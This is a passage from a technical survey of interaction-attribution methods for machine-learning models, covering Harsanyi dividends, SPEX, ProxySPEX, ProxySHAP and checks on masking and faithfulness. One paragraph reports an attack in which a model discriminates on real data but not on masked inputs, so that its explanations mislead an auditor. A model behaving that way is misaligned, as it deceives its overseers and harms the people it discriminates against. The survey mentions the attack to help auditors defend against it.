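With ten features there are 1,024 free numbers, and any choice of values for them reproduces the outputs exactly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that can be written either as three AND terms and one OR of two features, or as six AND terms. The shorter description does better on the optimiser's criterion because its total is 4 instead of 6.

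The criterion doesn't always produce a single answer, even for "not good". Both of these explanations give the outputs −1 for "not", 3 for "good" and −2 for the two together:

| Explanation | "not" | "good" | AND of both | OR of both | Total absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends only | −1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| With an OR term | −4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 8 |

Both explanations, and any weighted average of them, have a total of 8, and the two have the same number of non-zero terms. With dividends only, "good" is worth 3 by itself and the combination removes 4, whereas with the OR term, "good" has no individual effect and the AND term is only −1. The model's four outputs give no reason to prefer either explanation.

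Chen and colleagues found this ambiguity in a real network. They ran the optimiser twice on the same sentence and the same BERT sentiment model, starting from different values of γ. The 100 largest interactions of each kind overlapped by only 21% between the runs. They attribute the low overlap to different local minima with similar totals. However, the total is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. The runs must have reached tied solutions like the two above, or stopped before reaching a minimum. Either way, an analyst who publishes AND-OR interactions should repeat the extraction from several starting points.

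### Whether the same dividends recur

Since dividends reproduce any table of outputs, Li and Zhang looked for evidence that they represent something the network has learned. They reasoned that a learned pattern should appear in many inputs of the same category, push the network's predictions for those inputs in the same direction, and appear in other networks trained for the same task.

To compare inputs, they collected the sets that most often had large dividends within a category, now counting a dividend as large only if it was at least 10% of the largest. A collection of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60–80% of the large dividends in individual inputs. The sign of each set's dividend was also fairly consistent across inputs. The share of inputs with the more common sign, averaged over the sets, was usually above 80%, and this share can't be lower than 50%.

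These comparisons require features that correspond across inputs, as table columns already do. For images and point clouds, the researchers used labelled parts, such as the front wheel, seat and handle of a motorbike. The third word of one review has no natural counterpart in another, so the results do not carry over directly to text.

The overlap between networks rose from about 50% to 95% as the first network's list was restricted to larger dividends. Random sets usually overlapped by less than 5%, but that baseline is too low because large dividends mostly belong to small sets. Ten features have only 175 subsets with one to three members. If two networks each had 50 large dividends scattered at random among these, they would share about 29% by chance. The observed overlap is still higher, but a fair baseline would draw random sets of the same sizes.

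Ren, Li and colleagues had used a stricter measure that also compares the magnitudes of the dividends. It equals 1 when the absolute values are identical and 0 when no set has a non-zero dividend in both networks. For pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their starting parameters, the similarity was between 0.25 and 0.40 on three tabular datasets. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised it to between 0.45 and 0.63. Two networks can therefore have many of their largest dividends on the same sets while their complete lists differ considerably.

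Li and Zhang's best evidence comes from networks that had little to learn. They gave some training examples random labels in one experiment and added noise to the inputs in another. In both, the large dividends recurred less often and their signs became less consistent as the corruption increased. In a third experiment, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, and the networks made little use of combinations of image patches. If recurrence were only a product of the algebra, it should not depend on the quality of the training data.

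Chen and colleagues made agreement between networks part of the extraction. For each set, their method mainly penalises the largest interaction in any of the networks. If two networks each have an interaction of strength 1, the main penalty is 1 when both involve the same set and 2 when they involve different sets. The method found more shared interactions than separate extraction did for two BERT models, two larger language models and two image classifiers. Because the method rewards agreement, this increase is not independent evidence that the networks share patterns. A better test would be to extract interactions from two networks and look for them in a third network not used in the extraction.

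### Fine-tuning and newer models

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, computed AND-OR interactions for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset, they again found a few strong interactions and many close to zero. They report that an input typically has 50 to 150 interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also reports that a small set of strong interactions dominates predictions, based on 20 prompts for each model and dataset.

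Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how interactions change during supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers for a particular task). Within roughly the first 1,000 training steps, many interactions disappeared and a small set remained. The ones that disappeared were mostly high-order, meaning they involved many words, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled. Hardly any of them occurred in a second model trained on the same data. The remaining interactions mostly involved few words, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of them, measured by strength. With longer training, many new high-order interactions appeared, whose effects again largely cancelled, and the gap between training and test error widened.

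These results complicate the group's earlier claim. Before fine-tuning, the models had many above-threshold interactions that involved many words and nearly cancelled each other out. The 2024 bound is weakest when interactions nearly cancel. The researchers call these interactions "noise-like". If they are right, an interaction can exceed the threshold without being a pattern that the model relies on.

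Cancellation is not a reliable sign of noise either. The dividends of an exclusive or (XOR) are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to 0, but together they describe the rule completely.

Zhang and colleagues also used each group of interactions separately to predict the correct word. The interactions that survived fine-tuning gave a lower test error than those that disappeared. But the method converts the sum of a group's effects into a probability, and a sum of 0 becomes 50%. Any group whose effects cancel will predict poorly, so this test largely repeats the finding about cancellation. Masking inputs and comparing how well each group predicts the changes would provide separate evidence.

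The comparison between models is more informative, because cancellation does not require a second model to lack the same interactions. The strength of this evidence depends on which models the researchers compare. For the legal dataset, they compared two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, which probably share much of their original training. For a dataset of emotional comments, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with Llama 2.

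### From large dividends to concepts

Even where the counts are low, several choices in the experiments limit what can be concluded about a network, including the number of features. With ten features, a count of 30 large dividends roughly fits both a constant 3% of the subsets and the number of features raised to the power 1.5. At 20 features, the first pattern would give about 31,000 large dividends and the second about 89. The tests on language models used ten words throughout, so they cannot show which pattern is right.

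The results also depend on which words were tested. Ren, Gao and colleagues selected ten meaningful words from each text of at least 30 words, excluding common function words on a language-processing toolkit's standard list, which includes "not". The experiment therefore could not have found a separate dividend for "not" and "good". "Not" stayed in the text, so its influence was included in the dividends of other words. The researchers also discarded texts where masking the ten words made little difference to the model's confidence. The results apply to predictions that depend clearly on a few content words.

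Dividends below the threshold can still have a large combined effect. Suppose the largest dividend is 1 and 970 others are each 0.04. All 970 fall below the 5% threshold, but together they can change the output by almost 39. So besides counting the large dividends, one has to check that they reproduce the outputs on masked inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that most dividends below the threshold are actually zero. In their view, a network either has a pattern for a set, which gives a considerable dividend, or has none, in which case the terms of the alternating sum cancel exactly. A small non-zero result would be a coincidence. If so, the sorted dividends should show a clear gap between large values and zero. But they describe a roughly exponential decline below the threshold, so the count depends on where the threshold is set.

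Results from other researchers are less clear. In the bicycle-rental example of Xu and colleagues, most of the 1,024 scores were non-zero. But a single prediction can't refute a claim about most networks, and many of those scores may have been small. Also, if the masking produces strange inputs, a few large dividends may only summarise how the network reacts to those inputs.

The word "concept" also suggests something inside the network, but dividends depend only on its outputs. A lookup table with the same 1,024 outputs would have the same dividends. Ren, Li and colleagues partly accept this when they say that they study mathematical causality between a network's input and output. Li and Zhang also concede that it is hard to call the interactions an essential explanation of a network. Their evidence of recurrence supports a narrower claim, that some combinations of features affect the output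 in similar ways across inputs and networks. To find out whether a network represents such a combination internally, researchers would have to examine or alter its internal activity as well as its inputs.

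## Using sparsity and model structure to handle hundreds of features

A 300-word review contains about 20 billion sets of five words. If only a hundred of its subsets have large dividends, estimating every subset's score wastes almost all of the effort. One alternative is to search for the large dividends without listing every subset. This works only if there are few large dividends, and the evidence on that is mixed. Another is to compute exact scores from the model's known structure, or from that of a surrogate trained to imitate the model.

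### Many dividends in one measurement

The search is based on group testing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed testing soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to dividends.

Suppose a model's output on "Her acting never fails to impress" comes from three dividends, with invented values: 2 for "impress", −3 for "fails" and 5 for "never" and "fails" together. The analyst knows only that few dividends are non-zero. They divide the sentence into halves and keep or mask each half as a whole. The output is 0 with everything masked, 0 for "Her acting never", −1 for "fails to impress" and 4 for the full sentence. Treating the halves as two features gives three dividends, each of which is a sum of word-level dividends:

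| Halves involved | Sum | Word-level dividends in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Her acting never" only | 0 | none |
| "fails to impress" only | −1 | −3 and 2 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

To find out which words produce the 5, the analyst repeats the evaluations six times, each time with a different extra word masked throughout. Masking "never" or "fails" reduces the 5 to 0, and masking any other word leaves it unchanged, so the 5 is the dividend of the pair "never" and "fails". Masking "fails" changes the −1 to 2. A single dividend could only stay the same or drop to 0, so the −1 must be the sum of at least two dividends.

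A different grouping separates them. It puts "Her", "never" and "fails" in one group and "acting", "to" and "impress" in the other. The sum for the second group alone is 2, and the extra masks show that it belongs to "impress". Subtracting 2 from the earlier sum of −1 leaves −3, which behaves like a single dividend and belongs to "fails". The analyst has found all three dividends by evaluating 22 of the 64 coalitions.

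The sparse Möbius transform does the same with more groups, which may overlap. It finds each dividend that is alone in a sum, subtracts that dividend from the sums in the other groupings that contain it, and repeats until nothing is left to solve.

### Cost and assumptions of the sparse Möbius transform

If K subsets of the n features have non-zero dividends, the algorithm takes on the order of Kn model evaluations and Kn² computing steps. The factor of n in the evaluations comes from masking each feature in turn to identify the members of a subset. If each of these subsets has at most t members, a group-testing design masks several features at once and reduces the evaluations to the order of Kt log n. For example, ten masks are enough to identify one feature among 1,000, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

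In a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 non-zero dividends, Kang and colleagues recovered every dividend from on the order of 100,000 evaluations, about 10⁻²⁹⁴ per cent of the coalitions. The choice of coalitions doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so the model can process them all in parallel.

The guarantees hold with a probability that approaches 1 as n and K grow, but they rest on strong assumptions. The subsets with non-zero dividends must be randomly chosen. In the version that needs on the order of Kn model evaluations, every subset is equally likely, so with 100 features a typical interaction would involve about 50 of them. The version that needs fewer evaluations draws only from subsets with at most t members, which is closer to real models but still ignores how interactions overlap. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, words that interact strongly as a pair are likely to appear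 together in important triples too. The dividends of all other subsets must be exactly zero. A noise-tolerant version relaxes this requirement, but its proof assumes independent noise and large dividends of equal magnitude.

An adaptive search doesn't require the non-zero dividends to be at random locations. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, start with all subsets in one pool, split it repeatedly, and discard any pool whose dividends sum to zero. If s dividends are non-zero and none involves more than d features, this takes on the order of sd log(n/d) evaluations. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. However, each evaluation depends on the previous ones, so the search is slow for a large model. A variant with fewer sequential rounds takes about d times as many evaluations.

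The adaptive search assumes that no group of non-zero dividends sums to zero, instead of assuming that their locations are random. XOR violates this assumption because its dividends are 1, 1 and −2, so the search can discard all three at once. Erginbas and colleagues tested the method on simulated queries to networks from digital circuits and metabolism, where every term is positive because it counts a connection. Dividends are much more likely to cancel in a sentiment model.

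### Fourier coefficients and dividends

Real model outputs are noisy, and errors accumulate in dividends. In the paper on SPEX, a later method, Kang and colleagues report that the sparse Möbius transform fails in practice for this reason. SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead. The Fourier coefficient of a subset T is

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_S (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} v(S)

Half of the coalitions contain an even number of T's members and enter with a plus sign. The other half contain an odd number and enter with a minus sign. The coefficients reproduce the game exactly:

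v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} F(T)

The two descriptions of "not good" look quite different:

| Subset | Dividend | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {not} | −1 | 1.5 |
| {good} | 3 | −0.5 |
| {not, good} | −4 | −1 |

A dividend describes an AND, whereas a Fourier coefficient describes a parity, whose sign flips whenever the analyst adds or removes one of its features. A rule that is short in one description can therefore be very long in the other:

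| Rule on m features | Non-zero dividends | Non-zero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2^m |
| Parity, with outputs 1 and −1 | 2^m | 1 |
| OR | 2^m − 1 | 2^m |

The AND has so many coefficients because a feature's presence, x, equals (1 − y)/2, where y is −1 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. The product of m such factors has a term for every subset of the m features, each with coefficient 1/2^m or −1/2^m.

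If many models combine words by AND, dividends should give a shorter list than Fourier coefficients, but Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise. If a search controls the masking through eight groups and each of its 256 outputs has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the resulting error has standard deviation 16σ for the dividend of all eight groups but only σ/16 for a Fourier coefficient.

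The analyst can convert the coefficients into dividends afterwards:

a(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

For "good", this gives −2 × (−0.5 − 1) = 3. Splitting the dividends in the usual way gives Shapley-Taylor scores of any order, and the Banzhaf interaction index is (−2)^{|S|} F(S). But the factor 2^{|S|} also multiplies errors. An error of 0.05 in the sum of coefficients becomes 0.1 in a single-word dividend and 1.6 in a five-word dividend. Searching with Fourier coefficients makes the important subsets easier to find but doesn't make high-order dividends accurate.

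### SPEX: decoding interactions like a noisy message

In the experiments, SPEX first builds its masks by connecting each word at random to some of eight imaginary switches. A word is present when an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked inputs. A Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these inputs gives 256 sums, and each large coefficient of the original game is a term in one of them.

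To identify the subset behind a sum, SPEX repeats the 256 evaluations with certain words flipped, making present words absent and absent words present. Flipping "never" reverses the sign of the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails", while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. The pattern of signs over many flips identifies the subset. Noise can reverse some of the signs, so SPEX chooses the flips using an error-correcting code like those used in digital communication. With the published settings, the basic decoder works if the number of words in the subset plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can identify a three-word subset despite two wrong signs, but not a subset of six words.

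SPEX uses three independent sets of connections. Whenever SPEX finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding sums and tries to decode them again. The surrogate is the final list of coefficients.

The number of evaluations grows slowly with the length of the input. SPEX used 21,504 evaluations for 12–36 features and 43,008 for 974–1,992 features. At a hundredth of a second each, 43,008 evaluations take about seven minutes. For inputs of up to 14 features, evaluating every coalition takes fewer evaluations than SPEX.

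Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The features were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The researchers used R² to measure how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

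| Input | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction method | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
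| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible | 73 |

On short inputs, SPEX is no better than regression on all pairs, triples or sets of four, but it still runs when there are too many subsets to list. It leaves about half of the variation on DROP unexplained, so its list of about 60 terms is far from a full account of the model. As reviews get longer, both R² and the number of terms fall. Longer reviews probably have at least as many interactions, so SPEX is probably finding a smaller share of them.

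Estimated Shapley-Taylor scores predicted these outputs poorly. At order 2, their R² was 0.72 for the shortest reviews, 0.46 for 16–31 words and −0.30 for 32–63 words. At order 3, it fell to −711 for reviews of 16–31 words. Sampling error probably explains much of that figure, but the index is also not designed to predict outputs on random masks.

Researchers can use SPEX to look for the cause of a model's mistake. GPT-4o mini failed 92.1% of the time on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. According to single-word scores, both occurrences of "trolley" contributed to the mistake. SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had memorised the original puzzle. That explanation is plausible,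 but testing it would require rewording the problem without those four words.

### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of evaluations are too many for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by assuming that large Fourier coefficients are hierarchical, meaning that a subset with a large coefficient usually has smaller subsets with large coefficients too. The method has four steps:

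1. Draw random masks, keeping each feature with probability one half, and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. If cross-validation shows an improvement, re-estimate the retained coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

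Trees suit a hierarchy because they grow one split at a time. A tree that has already split on "never" can find the interaction with "fails" at its next split.

To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removed one feature at a time from each subset, and checked whether the remaining subset was also on the list. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. Part of this hierarchy may come from the choice of Fourier coefficients rather than from the models. An AND of five words has Fourier coefficients of equal size for all 32 of its subsets, so they are perfectly hierarchical even if no smaller group of those words has any effect.

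ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations on reviews of 256–512 words and on image-caption pairs with 60–85 features. It was about three times faster for the small review model and five times faster for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, including the time to fit the trees. The tests used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review.

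The same procedure works when the players are parts of a model instead of input features. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in a Llama language model as features and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of those heads. They used the fitted surrogate to decide which heads to remove. The reduced models answered new questions more accurately than models reduced using single-head scores, so the interactions were useful beyond describing the sampled outputs.

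### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees, then a correction

ProxySPEX extracts Fourier coefficients from boosted trees, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of them, or 4,096 at depth 6 and about a million at depth 10. ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees but computes interaction scores directly from their leaves. It draws coalitions evenly across sizes, so nearly empty and nearly full inputs are well represented.

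Each leaf of a surrogate tree has a value c, a set R of features that must be present to reach it, and a set L of features that must be absent. A tree that reproduces the scores for "not good" has a leaf with value 3, reached when "good" is present and "not" is absent. This leaf contributes 3 to the dividend of "good" and −3 to that of the pair. The leaf for "not" alone has value −1, so it contributes −1 to "not" and 1 to the pair. The leaf for both words has value −2 and contributes −2 to the pair. The pair's total is −3 + 1 − 2 = −4, which is its correct dividend.

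In general, a leaf contributes c or −c to every subset that consists of R and any selection from L. These subsets can be numerous, but their Shapley-Taylor shares add up to a simple expression. Let R have r features and L have l features. If a subset S of size k lies within R and L and has u of its members in L, the leaf adds

(−1)^u · c · k · (r + u − k)! (l − u + k − 1)! / (r + l)!

to its score at order k. It adds nothing to the score of a subset that includes any other feature. For the leaf worth 3, this gives −3 × 2 × 0! × 1!/2! = −3. Computing one score takes a single pass over the leaves, and similar expressions exist for the other indices, including Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values. In tests on nine datasets, this was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients.

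These scores are exact for the trees, which only approximate the model. ProxySHAP can correct the difference, because linearity gives

score(model) = score(surrogate) + score(model − surrogate)

Suppose the surrogate for "not good" only adds up the Shapley values, −3 and 1. Subtracting its outputs from the model's leaves 0, 2, 2 and 0 for the four coalitions. The surrogate's pair score is 0 and the pair score of the differences is 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4, so they add up to the correct score, −4.

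With all coalitions available, the correction makes the scores exact for the original model. With only a sample of them, ProxySHAP uses SHAP-IQ to estimate the correction from the same coalitions it used to train the trees, which adds noise. The correction helps when the surrogate's errors affect the scores more than this noise does, which is usually true for pairs in small inputs. It made the scores worse on Splice, a dataset with 60 features. For CLIP, it brought no improvement and took about ten times as long. The correction also makes almost every score non-zero, whereas the uncorrected trees give non-zero scores only to subsets whose features occur together on some path.

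Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets:

| Data | Datasets | Features | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and film reviews | 6 | 14–25 | Neural networks |
| Tables with up to 25 columns | 22 | 12–25 | TabPFN, a pretrained neural network |
| Tables with more than 25 columns | 24 | 30–1,776 | Boosted trees |
| Molecules | 2 | 25 and 35 | Graph neural networks |

In tests on about 30 predictions per dataset, ProxySHAP had a lower relative squared error than KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX and the other sampling methods, often by several orders of magnitude. This error is the total squared error of the scores divided by the total of the squared exact scores. The comparison covered Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, so it doesn't show how accurate the Shapley-Taylor scores are.

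The benchmark is weaker evidence for neural networks with hundreds of features than its size suggests. Measuring the error requires exact scores, which are available for large inputs only if the model has a convenient structure. All seven datasets with more than 100 features use boosted trees as the original model, so ProxySHAP is using trees to imitate other trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and point to good results on other kinds of model, but those tests had at most 35 features, except for synthetic games with 70 and 90 features and the CLIP experiment with about 60–72. Exact scores were unavailable for CLIP, so the researchers measured how well the explanations predicted the effects of adding and removing features. ProxySHAP did better on this measure than ProxySPEX and the original regression method.

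The tree settings also matter. The default was 100 trees of depth 6, but 2,000 trees of depth 3 gave much lower errors on datasets with more than 1,000 features. For a wide table, it makes sense to try many shallow trees before running more model evaluations.

### Models that allow exact scores

If the original model is itself a tree ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs, the analyst doesn't need a surrogate. Suppose masking replaces a column's value with the value from a background row. For each leaf, the analyst compares the explained row with the background row. A column must be present if only the explained value satisfies the leaf's conditions on that column, and absent if only the background value does. If both values satisfy them, the column doesn't matter, and if neither does, the leaf is unreachable. The columns that must be present or absent give the sets R and L for the leaf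 formula. Averaging the results over the background rows gives exact scores for that masking convention. Thies and colleagues used 50 background rows to compute exact scores for large tables.

Tensor trains allow exact scores even when every dividend is non-zero. A tensor train assigns two small matrices to each feature, one for when the feature is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the chosen matrices in order, with a fixed vector at each end, gives the output. Because the alternating sum separates by feature, the dividend of S takes only one such multiplication, using the presence matrix minus the absence matrix for each feature in S and the absence matrix for every other feature. An OR of 100 features has 2^100 − 1 non-zero dividends, but its matrices are only two by two, since they only need to track whether any feature has been present so far. For a neural network, the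 scores are exact only for the tensor train fitted to it.

Some Gaussian processes have a similar advantage. A Gaussian process predicts by adding up the similarities between the new input and each training example, with a weight α_j for example j. In the additive form, the similarity is a product over features,

Π_i (1 + k_ij)

where k_ij compares the input with example j on feature i alone. If masking a feature removes its k_ij, the dividend of S is

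a(S) = Σ_j α_j Π_{i ∈ S} k_ij

There are again 2^n dividends, but the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor weights depend only on subset size, so each training example requires only the total of its products for each size. Adding the features one at a time computes these totals in about n²/2 steps, without listing the subsets. Averaging over independent features removes k_ij in this way if each k_ij averages zero over the data. The formula may fail with other masking conventions.

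A network can also be designed to have few non-zero dividends. HarsanyiNet, which Quanshi Zhang's group introduced in 2023, allows a hidden unit to be active only if all the units it draws on are active. Each unit therefore works as an AND over a particular set of input features. If masking any of those features switches the unit off, and masking other features doesn't change its value, then its contribution to the output is a dividend of exactly that set. One run of the network gives all the dividends, and there can't be more non-zero ones than there are units. However, a hospital that already uses another network would have to train and validate a HarsanyiNet to replace it, and the new network's dividends wouldn't explain the old one's decisions.

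### Recognising a failed search

If a model has many interactions of similar size, too many large coefficients fall into each of SPEX's sums and the decoder can't separate them. The signs of this are a low R² on fresh masks and a list of recovered interactions that keeps growing as the budget increases. Increasing the number of switches spreads the coefficients over more sums. If R² still barely improves, there is probably no short list of interactions for that input.

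Trees fail to find a large interaction when none of its smaller subsets has a large effect. Suppose the output depends on the parity of five particular words, meaning whether an odd number of them is present. Over random masks, splitting on any one of the words leaves the average output unchanged, so the split doesn't improve a greedy tree's fit. Boosted trees predicted poorly in Butler and colleagues' simulations with ten five-feature parities. The analyst would again see a low R², but SPEX handles this case well because each parity is a single Fourier coefficient. If SPEX predicts the outputs much better than the trees do, a likely reason is that some large interactions lack large subsets.

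A surrogate with a high R² can still make a serious error. Suppose a model adds 1 for each of ten features and another 9 when all ten are present. A surrogate that only adds 1 per feature has an R² of 0.97 over all 1,024 coalitions because it is wrong on just one. That coalition is the full input, where the model outputs 19 and the surrogate outputs 10. The analyst can detect this error by comparing the two on the full input, which takes one evaluation.

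Random masks cause a related problem for long texts. If each of 300 words is kept with probability one half, nearly every masked input has between 120 and 180 words. A surrogate fitted to such inputs has no data on nearly full texts, or on the nearly empty inputs that define the dividends of small subsets. When SPEX or ProxySPEX reports a dividend for two or three words, the analyst should also compute it directly from the model, which takes four evaluations for two words and eight for three. If the values disagree, the surrogate may still be accurate for half-masked text, but its converted score is not the dividend.

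## Checking subset scores before relying on them

A dividend computed directly from the model can be no more reliable than the masked inputs used to compute it. The analyst should check the masking first, because the later tests use the same masked inputs and can't reveal a problem with them. The analyst can then test whether the scores predict outputs that weren't used to compute them, and whether they agree with structure known from other sources.

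### Interactions that come from the masking

Take the model f = x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction term, on data where x₁ always equals x₂ and both average zero. Conditional filling replaces a missing feature with its expected value given the other feature. Since each feature determines the other, one feature alone gives the full output, 2x₁. Independent filling replaces the missing feature with its overall average, so one feature alone gives x₁.

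| Filling | v(∅) | One feature | Both features | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | 2x₁ | 2x₁ | 2x₁ − 2x₁ − 2x₁ + 0 = −2x₁ |
| Independent | 0 | x₁ | 2x₁ | 2x₁ − x₁ − x₁ + 0 = 0 |

The problem also arises when features are only partly correlated, as the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 showed. For normally distributed features with equal variances and correlation ρ, Bordt and von Luxburg derive a pair dividend of −ρ(x₁ + x₂) under conditional filling. When the two features are identical, each has a Shapley value of x₁ under both kinds of filling even though the pair dividends differ, so agreement between single-feature scores does not show that the pair scores agree.

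Researchers disagree about which filling is right, largely because the two measure different things. Both scores are correct: conditional filling gives −2x₁ because the second feature adds no information once the first is known, and independent filling gives 0 because the model adds its inputs. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeats a suggestion that conditional filling suits scientific work, where the aim is to understand the data, and independent filling suits cases where someone has to explain the model itself.

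Independent filling has its own weakness, because it can give different scores to models that make identical predictions on real inputs. For example, x₁ + x₂ + 3(x₁ − x₂)² makes the same predictions as the model above, because x₁ = x₂ on every real input and the squared term is therefore zero. But masking one feature with a baseline of 0 makes the squared term 3x₁², and the pair's dividend becomes −6x₁². Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that explanations based on independent filling can be unstable in this way, and they warn that this matters for models that a company retrains regularly. Retraining could change the explanation a great deal even if it hardly changes the predictions.

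The squared term affects only inputs that never occur in the data, and someone who wants to deceive an auditor can exploit such inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that masking creates, so its explanations look harmless. Filling in the masked features with a generative model makes these inputs more realistic, but the analyst then has to validate the generative model as well.

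For a table of numbers, the analyst can replace the model with a plain sum of the columns as a control, then recompute the pair scores with the same masking. Any interaction that appears must come from the masking. For text, the analyst can compare two ways of removing words, such as deleting them and replacing them with a mask token. If the sign of a pair's dividend changes between the two, the analyst should not attribute the interaction to the model alone.

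The choice of filling matters more on some datasets than on others. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared independent filling with values from similar rows of the data. On medical-insurance data, the two feature rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80–0.82. On California house prices, it was only 0.47–0.58, and strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude changed most. Oh recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

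Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and masking each group as a whole. If the groups are independent of one another, both kinds of filling give the same game. In the example, masking x₁ and x₂ together makes them one feature, which scores 2x₁ with either kind of filling. As usual with grouping, this hides interactions inside the group.

Averaging over too few fill-in rows can also create false interactions, because noise accumulates in the dividends of large subsets. Bordt and von Luxburg explained a nearest-neighbour classifier using 500 rows for each coalition, and found four- and five-way effects that partly disappeared with 5,000 rows. Using all 133,549 rows changed the overall picture little, although many small high-order scores were still imprecise at 5,000. The single-feature effects were already accurate with 500 rows. A user can check for this problem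 by using ten times as many rows and seeing which interactions remain.

### Predicting outputs on new masks

The next check looks for missing interactions and for scores that fit only the sampled coalitions. Adding up the scores within a coalition S gives a prediction of the model's output:

v̂(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{∅ ≠ T ⊆ S} I(T)

Here I(T) is the score of T, and subsets without a score count as 0. R² compares these predictions with the real outputs:

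R² = 1 − Σ_S [v(S) − v̂(S)]² / Σ_S [v(S) − v̄]²

The sums run over the test coalitions, and v̄ is the average output on them. For "not good", the Shapley values of −3 and 1 give these predictions:

| Coalition | Model's output | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {not} | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| {good} | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| {not, good} | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 8. The outputs average 0 and their squares add up to 14, so R² is 1 − 8/14, or about 0.43. With the three dividends instead of the two Shapley values, R² is 1.

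The Shapley values add up to exactly v(N), the value for the full input, even though they don't capture the negation. Matching v(N) proves little, because anyone can choose scores with the right sum. Scores of 100 for "not" and −102 for "good" also add up to −2, but their R² is about −1,515. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method automatically passes this check if its definition guarantees the total. Butler and colleagues note that Shapley values have had an R² below 0 in tests on masked inputs, which is worse than always predicting the average.

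Scores must be tested on coalitions that were not used to fit them. Suppose an analyst fits a score for each word using only the outputs for ∅, {not} and {good}. Scores of −1 and 3 fit all three perfectly, so R² on those coalitions is 1. For the full text, however, the scores predict 2 and the model outputs −2. The same can happen with hundreds of scores and a similar number of sampled coalitions. Butler and colleagues therefore tested each explanation on 1,000 separate coalitions. At a hundredth of a second per evaluation, this would take ten seconds per explanation.

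The test masks should resemble the changes the reader cares about. Random masks rarely leave a long text nearly complete, so an analyst who wants to know the effect of small deletions should separately test coalitions that are missing only one or two words.

R² can also be extreme when the output hardly varies. The ten-feature OR outputs 1 on all but one of its 1,024 coalitions, and the Shapley-Taylor scores at k = 2 have an R² of about −3,300 over all of them. The typical error of 1.8 is easier to interpret, and it is still large for an output that never exceeds 1.

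Other faithfulness measures exist, such as how quickly the output falls as the analyst removes the highest-scoring features. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that these measures often rank methods differently, so analysts should report which measure they used and on which masks.

### Comparing the scores with language and speech

Scores can pass both checks and still be hard to interpret. In some fields, researchers already know which parts of an input belong together and can check whether the scores reflect those groupings. Singhvi and colleagues did this for language, speech and image models in 2024. They used the simplified pair measure described earlier, not the Shapley-Taylor index.

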